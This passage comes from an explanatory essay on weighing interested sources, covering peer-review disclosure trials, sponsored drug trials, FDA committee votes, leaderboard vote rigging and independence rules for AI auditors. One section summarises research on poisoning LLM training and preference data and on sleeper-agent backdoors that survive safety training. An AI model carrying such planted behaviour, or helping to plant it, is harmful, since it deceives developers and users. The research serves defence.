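The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment may have guessed its purpose. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested disclosure during actual peer review at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over nearly four years, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts. For each manuscript, some reviewers received the authors' statement of interests and others did not.

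Reviewers who received the disclosure statement gave an average rating of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the statement and 2.85 without it, so disclosure if anything raised the rating. Allowing for chance, it could have lowered these ratings by about 0.05 points. In an earlier survey, the journal's editors had said it would typically take a difference of 0.4 points to change their decision.

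Most reviewers remembered the statement, and they strongly believed that they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. John and colleagues note that nobody had told the reviewers how to do this. A reviewer who learns that a company paid for a study could recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or ask for another opinion, and there is no agreement on which is right. Published peer reviews suggest that most reviewers don't raise the matter. In *Conflict of interest in the peer review process*, a survey of 259 studies, at most 2% of reviewers commented on funding or on anyone's conflicts.

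This trial is a weaker test of commercial stakes than its size suggests. Only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict listed money from a company, and many of the others had government or nonprofit grants. For those 115, disclosure could have lowered the average rating by up to 0.24 points or raised it by up to 0.30.

The two studies also presented the information differently. The doctors in Kesselheim's study read three summaries with different funders, while the journal's reviewers saw one manuscript and one set of interests. John and colleagues point out that a disclosure is easier to overlook when readers see only one. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors read a single summary and disclosure had no effect. This fits the 2011 remedy, since in both cases readers seem to discount more when they can compare sources.

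### Do language models discount untrustworthy sources?

Language models now read web pages and report what they find. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models take account of a text's source. They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction, and gave each a matching web address. They instructed the models to judge the quality of the sources and disregard the untrustworthy ones.

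Models had to decline to answer a question when the only relevant source was bad, choose between a good source and a bad one that contradicted it, and write a summary without using the bad source. The table shows how often three models failed when the bad source was an imitation 4chan post. In the last two rows, the good source was an imitation *New York Times* article.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
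|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from the bad source alone | 99.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Choose the good source's answer | 13.0% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Keep the bad source out of a summary | 31.2% | 4.7% | 54.3% |

The models could identify the better sources but often did not apply that judgment in their answers. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included in its summary a grant program mentioned only in the fan fiction. In another, it described a Reuters article as more trustworthy than the alternative, but answered that it didn't know which was right.

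Like people, the models did better when they were given a good source alongside the bad one. For o3, the failure rate fell from 99% to 3%. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since choosing between two answers could be easier for a model than declining to give one.

Developers have since replaced the tested models several times, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The test also concerns the quality of sources, not their stake. A company's report on its own product can be careful, well written and still biased, without any of the signs that mark a 4chan post as unreliable. In a second version of the test, Ahdritz and Kleiman used real news articles from reliable and unreliable websites, which are more alike in style. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24.0% of these, compared with an average of 9.3% on the artificial documents. A company report might be even harder to discount.

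The 2026 experiments by Chae and colleagues and in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* also give little reason to rely on how a model reacts to a label.

### Putting the label into a calculation

An analyst with a reference set can estimate the bias directly instead of relying on anyone's reaction to a label. In the coin-jar experiment, the advisers paid for accuracy could serve as the reference. Their advice averaged $16.48, which was $7.68 lower than the average from advisers with a disclosed conflict, so an analyst could subtract $7.68 to correct the conflicted advice. Readers saw the disclosure but didn't know the size of the offset, so they removed only about half of the inflation.

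The analyst would have to measure the offset under the same disclosure rule as the advice. Advisers with an undisclosed stake had an offset of only $3.68, and subtracting that from advice given with disclosure would leave it $4 too high. Telling annotators about their labels, like telling them about a correction, can therefore make an old offset out of date.

Disclosure can make advice less useful even to someone who corrects perfectly for its average bias, because some advisers exaggerated far more than others once their stake was disclosed. The standard deviation of the advisers' average advice was $4.81 when the stake was undisclosed and $8.40 when it was disclosed. Under the weighting formula for biased reports, an adviser with a disclosed stake would get about a third of the weight of one with an undisclosed stake. That figure is rough, since a few extreme advisers among the 21 could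 account for much of the spread.

A calculation can also adjust reports from the same kind of source by different amounts. The doctors in Kesselheim's study discounted every industry trial by about the same amount. An analyst with enough past cases could estimate one offset for companies that publish their test plans in advance and another for those that don't. Others could then check and update both figures, which they can't do with a reader's private sense of how much to doubt a company.

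A developer can hide labels from an LLM judge, but people will usually see them. Research on anchoring suggests that the order in which people see numbers affects their judgment. In the earlier failure-rate example, correction raised the developer's figure from 20% to 30%. A reader who first sees "20%, reported by the developer" may not raise their estimate all the way to 30%. Printing the corrected figure first, followed by the developer's figure and the reason for the difference, would be safer.

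When there is no reference set, there is no offset to subtract, but a label can still trigger a fixed response that doesn't depend on how skeptical the reader feels. John and colleagues suggest that journal editors could send manuscripts with serious conflicts of interest to an extra reviewer or an expert in methods. A developer could get an outsider's opinion on every close vote by an interested annotator.

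## When is exclusion the better choice?

A reader can correct a biased report only if they know about the source's stake, can measure the bias, and are making a decision that tolerates a little error. The people affected also have to accept a result that an interested party helped to produce. If any of these conditions fails, exclusion may be the better choice, though it can remove the most knowledgeable source.

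### Hidden stakes

Someone who votes on a public leaderboard to promote a company's model has no reason to disclose it, so the operators don't know which votes to label. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues simulated such campaigns using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that it would take about a thousand in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), and worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on stronger defenses.

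A few votes can change a close ranking even when nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports a case in which removing two votes out of more than 57,000 changed which model came first. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would rarely change the result.

The operators can't exclude people whose stakes they don't know about, so they can only refuse votes from everyone who hasn't proved who they are. This loses many votes but can still be worthwhile. Suppose two models are equally good, and the operators have 10,000 anonymous votes and 400 from people whose identity and employer they have checked. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the anonymous votes and 2.5 for the verified ones. But if 10% of the anonymous voters always choose model A, A's share among them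 rises to 55%. Once rigged votes exceed about 5% of the anonymous votes, the verified votes give the better estimate, even though using them alone discards 96% of the data.

A rule that excludes only people who declare a stake is much weaker, because people can keep their votes by hiding it. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 voters worked for company A and gave it a false share of 59%. If half of them hide their employer and the analyst drops the other half, A's share is still 56%. Labeling also gives people a reason to hide a stake, but a weaker one, because a corrected vote still has some influence.

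### No way to measure the bias

A reader with no reference set would give a biased report little weight anyway, so excluding it loses little information as long as other evidence exists. Exclusion may even protect that evidence, if developers' results discourage outside testers the way insider trading discourages analysts.

Medicine offers the best-measured comparison, because researchers have spent decades comparing company-funded trials with other trials. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers that made such comparisons. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of independent trials report that a drug works, the first ratio implies that about 64% of sponsored trials will.

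Some of this gap may come from better drugs rather than bias, because companies can test drugs privately and drop those that look weak before a large trial. But drug quality does not explain why sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed with their own results less often than other studies' conclusions did.

Checking a trial's methods doesn't reveal the sponsor's bias. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials assigned patients at random and kept track of them about as well as other trials did, and were more often properly blinded. But a company can run a careful trial and still compare its drug with a weak competitor, or with too low a dose of the competitor. Heres and colleagues' *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006) examined company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. The overall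 result favored the sponsor's drug in 90% of them, so trials with different sponsors reached contradictory conclusions about which drug was best.

Readers can't use even this large body of research to correct the result of a single trial. The ratio of 1.27 describes how often sponsored trials are favorable, not how much they exaggerate a drug's effect. Nineteen papers in the Cochrane review compared the size of effects, but their results were too different to combine. If a sponsored trial finds that a drug prevents 30 heart attacks per 1,000 patients, a reader doesn't know whether to subtract two or 20.

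This is a good argument for ignoring sponsored trials when there are enough others. For a new drug, though, the company's trials may be the only ones, and they may be better blinded than the evidence that would replace them. Reviewers of medical evidence therefore usually keep sponsored trials and look harder for signs of bias. Cochrane's main tool for assessing trials, RoB 2, has no separate item for funding. Bero argued in 2013 that funding should be a separate item because sponsored trials are biased in ways that the other items don't cover. Sterne replied that reviewers should assess the ways a sponsor could distort a trial, such as withholding results, because funding alone doesn't show that any of them happened.

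Developers and outsiders have rarely reported results for the same AI model and benchmark, so AI evaluation has much less data for comparing the two. A reader can reasonably set aside a developer's figure when a competent outsider has run the same test, but if nobody else has run it, excluding that figure leaves no estimate.

### A few inputs that do lasting damage

Correcting for an offset relies on the assumption that a few biased reports do little harm, which is fair for an average but not for a model's training data.

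Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 hostile documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in any of them, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The extra clean text therefore didn't dilute the attack. The fault only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment doesn't show that more dangerous behavior would be as easy to plant.

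False information can also be hard to notice after training. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as an uncorrupted model on standard medical benchmarks.

Preference data are vulnerable too. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that corrupting 0.5% of the preference data was enough to make a model trained with DPO behave harmfully, while attacks on methods that use a separate reward model needed to corrupt 4% or more.

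An offset can't repair a planted fault, because an offset corrects a tendency that runs through all of a source's reports, while a planted fault may appear only in rare situations. The developer also can't subtract the fault from a finished model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that deliberately planted bad behavior could survive standard safety training.

When a hidden fault could cause a large loss, the size of that loss matters more than the average quality of the source. Suppose a batch of text from an unknown source would improve a chatbot enough to be worth $20,000 to its developer, but a hidden fault in the batch would cost $10 million. The developer should reject the batch if the chance of a fault is above 0.2%, however good most of the text is. A label would change this only if it helped the developer find the fault. Screening individual documents helps less than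 it seems to, because a filter that catches 99% of hostile documents would still let through 250 out of 25,000.

A developer worried about sabotage should exclude sources that it can't identify or hold responsible, rather than exclude sources simply because they have a commercial interest. A company's employee who writes example answers under their own name could lose their job and reputation, and the developer can trace every answer back to them. The author of an anonymous web page may seem disinterested but doesn't face these risks.

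The developer can also exclude a source from training but still learn from it. If a hostile rival submits prompts that make the model fail, testers can run them to confirm the failures without adding anything the rival wrote to the training data.

### Giving evidence and giving the verdict

For centuries, English courts did not let anyone who stood to gain from a case testify in it, on the theory that the temptation to lie was too strong. The rule often silenced the only people who knew what had happened, and critics including the philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked it. In 1843 Parliament let people with a financial interest testify, and in 1851 it extended this to the parties themselves in most civil cases. Since then, the other side has been able to cite a witness's interest as a reason to doubt the testimony.

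Courts did not become more tolerant of interested judges. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), magistrates convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after a clerk joined them in the room where they decided the case. The clerk's law firm represented someone who was suing the motorcyclist over the same accident. The higher court accepted the magistrates' statement that they had not consulted the clerk, but overturned the conviction anyway. Lord Hewart wrote that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

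Other people can correct for a witness's bias more easily than for a judge's. A witness adds one piece of evidence, and the court can question the witness, ask for documents and hear from the other side. A judge decides how much weight all the evidence gets, so any bias the judge has directly affects the result, and nobody adjusts the judge's vote to correct for it.

Cochrane uses the same division. Its reviewers accept trials by drug companies as evidence, but employees of companies with an interest in the result may not write the reviews. At least two-thirds of a review's authors must have no relevant financial conflict.

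#### Votes on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the FDA makes the final decision. Many of the experts have worked for drug companies, so researchers can check whether excluding them would have changed the votes.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. About 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of members stepped aside. At the meetings about particular drugs, excluding everyone with a conflict would usually have made the vote less favorable to the drug, but would never have reversed the majority. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the drug industry's influence, so his employer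 would have wanted a different result.

Excluding advisers with ties to drug makers can reverse a committee's decision, as a February 2005 vote just after the study period shows. The committee voted 17–15 that Vioxx could return to the market and 17–13 that Bextra should stay, though both painkillers had been linked to heart attacks. The *New York Times* reported that ten of the 32 advisers had ties to the makers of these drugs or of a similar one, and that they had voted 9–1 in favor of each. Without them, the committee would have voted 14–8 against Vioxx and 12–8 against Bextra. Two months later, the FDA asked Bextra's maker to withdraw it. Vioxx never returned to the market.

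*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug. Members who served on the sponsor's advisory board and no competitor's had about five times the odds. For a member otherwise equally likely to vote either way, these are chances of 60% and 83%. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no bias toward the sponsor.

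These findings are consistent with each other if conflicts matter mainly in close votes. Suppose six members of a seven-person committee are each equally likely to vote either way. Replacing an undecided seventh member with someone from the sponsor's advisory board raises the chance of approval from 50% to about 60%. If the other six agree, the seventh vote doesn't affect the outcome. Most committees may therefore reach the same decision with or without their conflicted members, but nobody knows beforehand which votes will be close.

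None of these studies proves that the money caused the votes. A specialist who treats severe arthritis may value painkillers more highly and also be more likely to get offers of work from the companies that make them. Excluding everyone with a financial tie could leave a committee short of people with experience using the drugs to treat patients, and US law lets the FDA grant waivers when it needs a particular person's expertise. Pham-Kanter's results support a narrower rule that excludes members with ties only to the sponsor and keeps those who also work with its competitors. Excluded specialists could still present evidence and answer questions, then leave before the vote.

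That arrangement also addresses public trust. Participants in the prediction-market experiment by Choo and colleagues ignored accurate prices because they suspected manipulation. People could likewise ignore a committee's advice if they suspect its members, even when every vote is honest.

### Who may audit an AI company?

The case for exclusion is strongest for auditors of AI developers, because they give the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors own no direct shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they own. It also recommends that pay not depend on the findings, and that people who move between auditors and developers wait before working on audits of their former employer or client. Auditing firms should also keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that assess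 AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they would benefit if such audits became common.

Under these rules, the developer can correct factual errors in a draft, add evidence, and have its objections recorded, but it can't steer the conclusions. If it refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as the buyer does in Milgrom's model of the salesman.

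The paper acknowledges that strict exclusion could leave too few qualified auditors, because many experts own shares in AI companies. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. As a compromise, the paper proposes letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. The employees can show the team where to look without deciding what the findings mean.

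*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar tension in writing the tests. Developers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models, but outsiders may lack the information and skills that some tests require. The paper proposes nine criteria for choosing among governments, their contractors, grant-funded outsiders and the developers themselves, so the choice can differ by test.

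#### Separating the auditor from the client's money

An auditor that owns no shares in a developer may still want to be hired again. In other fields, an auditor's independence is considered at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose fees came equally from six AI developers would get about 17% from each, which exceeds both limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher limit, and it calls for progress by the end of 2026 on payment methods that don't depend on the company being audited.

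*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Leading developers would each contribute a share of what they invest in general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%, or about $10–50 million per company at the spending levels the paper cites. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that a basic audit costs $300,000–$600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more, so contributions of that size would pay for many audits.

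The plan responds to the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run the fund, rotate assessors after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. They model the plan on Germany's TÜV inspection associations. More than 20 business owners formed the first of these after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865, which shows that interested parties can pay for credible inspections.

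A pooled fund stops a developer from dropping an auditor who criticizes it, but doesn't remove the interests that all developers share. If the whole industry prefers lenient standards, every assessor would depend on a single fund paid for by companies with that preference. The proposal gives the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, a role in starting the fund. Whether the fund works would therefore depend on who sits on the nonprofit's board and whether developers could stop paying after a bad report.

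#### What Illinois and the White House require

Illinois has the only US AI law that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check that they meet the law's requirements for managing catastrophic risks. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

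| | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | No direct shares for lead auditors, disclosure for others | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Not defined |
| Pay | Must not depend on the result | Must not depend on the result | Not defined |
| Who receives the findings | Full report to the board and sometimes regulators, summary to the public | High-level summary to the public within 30 days | Committee of the company's board |

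Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's safety controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but anyone can check the criticism against the two-page accord. The six companies that signed it have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

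The Illinois rules are clearer but let the developer choose the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the developer may pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. An auditor could still go easy on a client to keep its business. The developer also publishes the summary, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes, and DLA Piper finds that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Outsiders might therefore see an independent auditor's harsh findings only in the developer's words. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the auditor certify that the public summary is fair.

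Illinois also requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. Many of those experts have worked for the developers and may still own shares in them. If the ban on financial interests covers shares that an auditor's employees own, few firms may qualify. If it covers only the firm's own investments, someone with a large personal stake in the developer could lead the audit.
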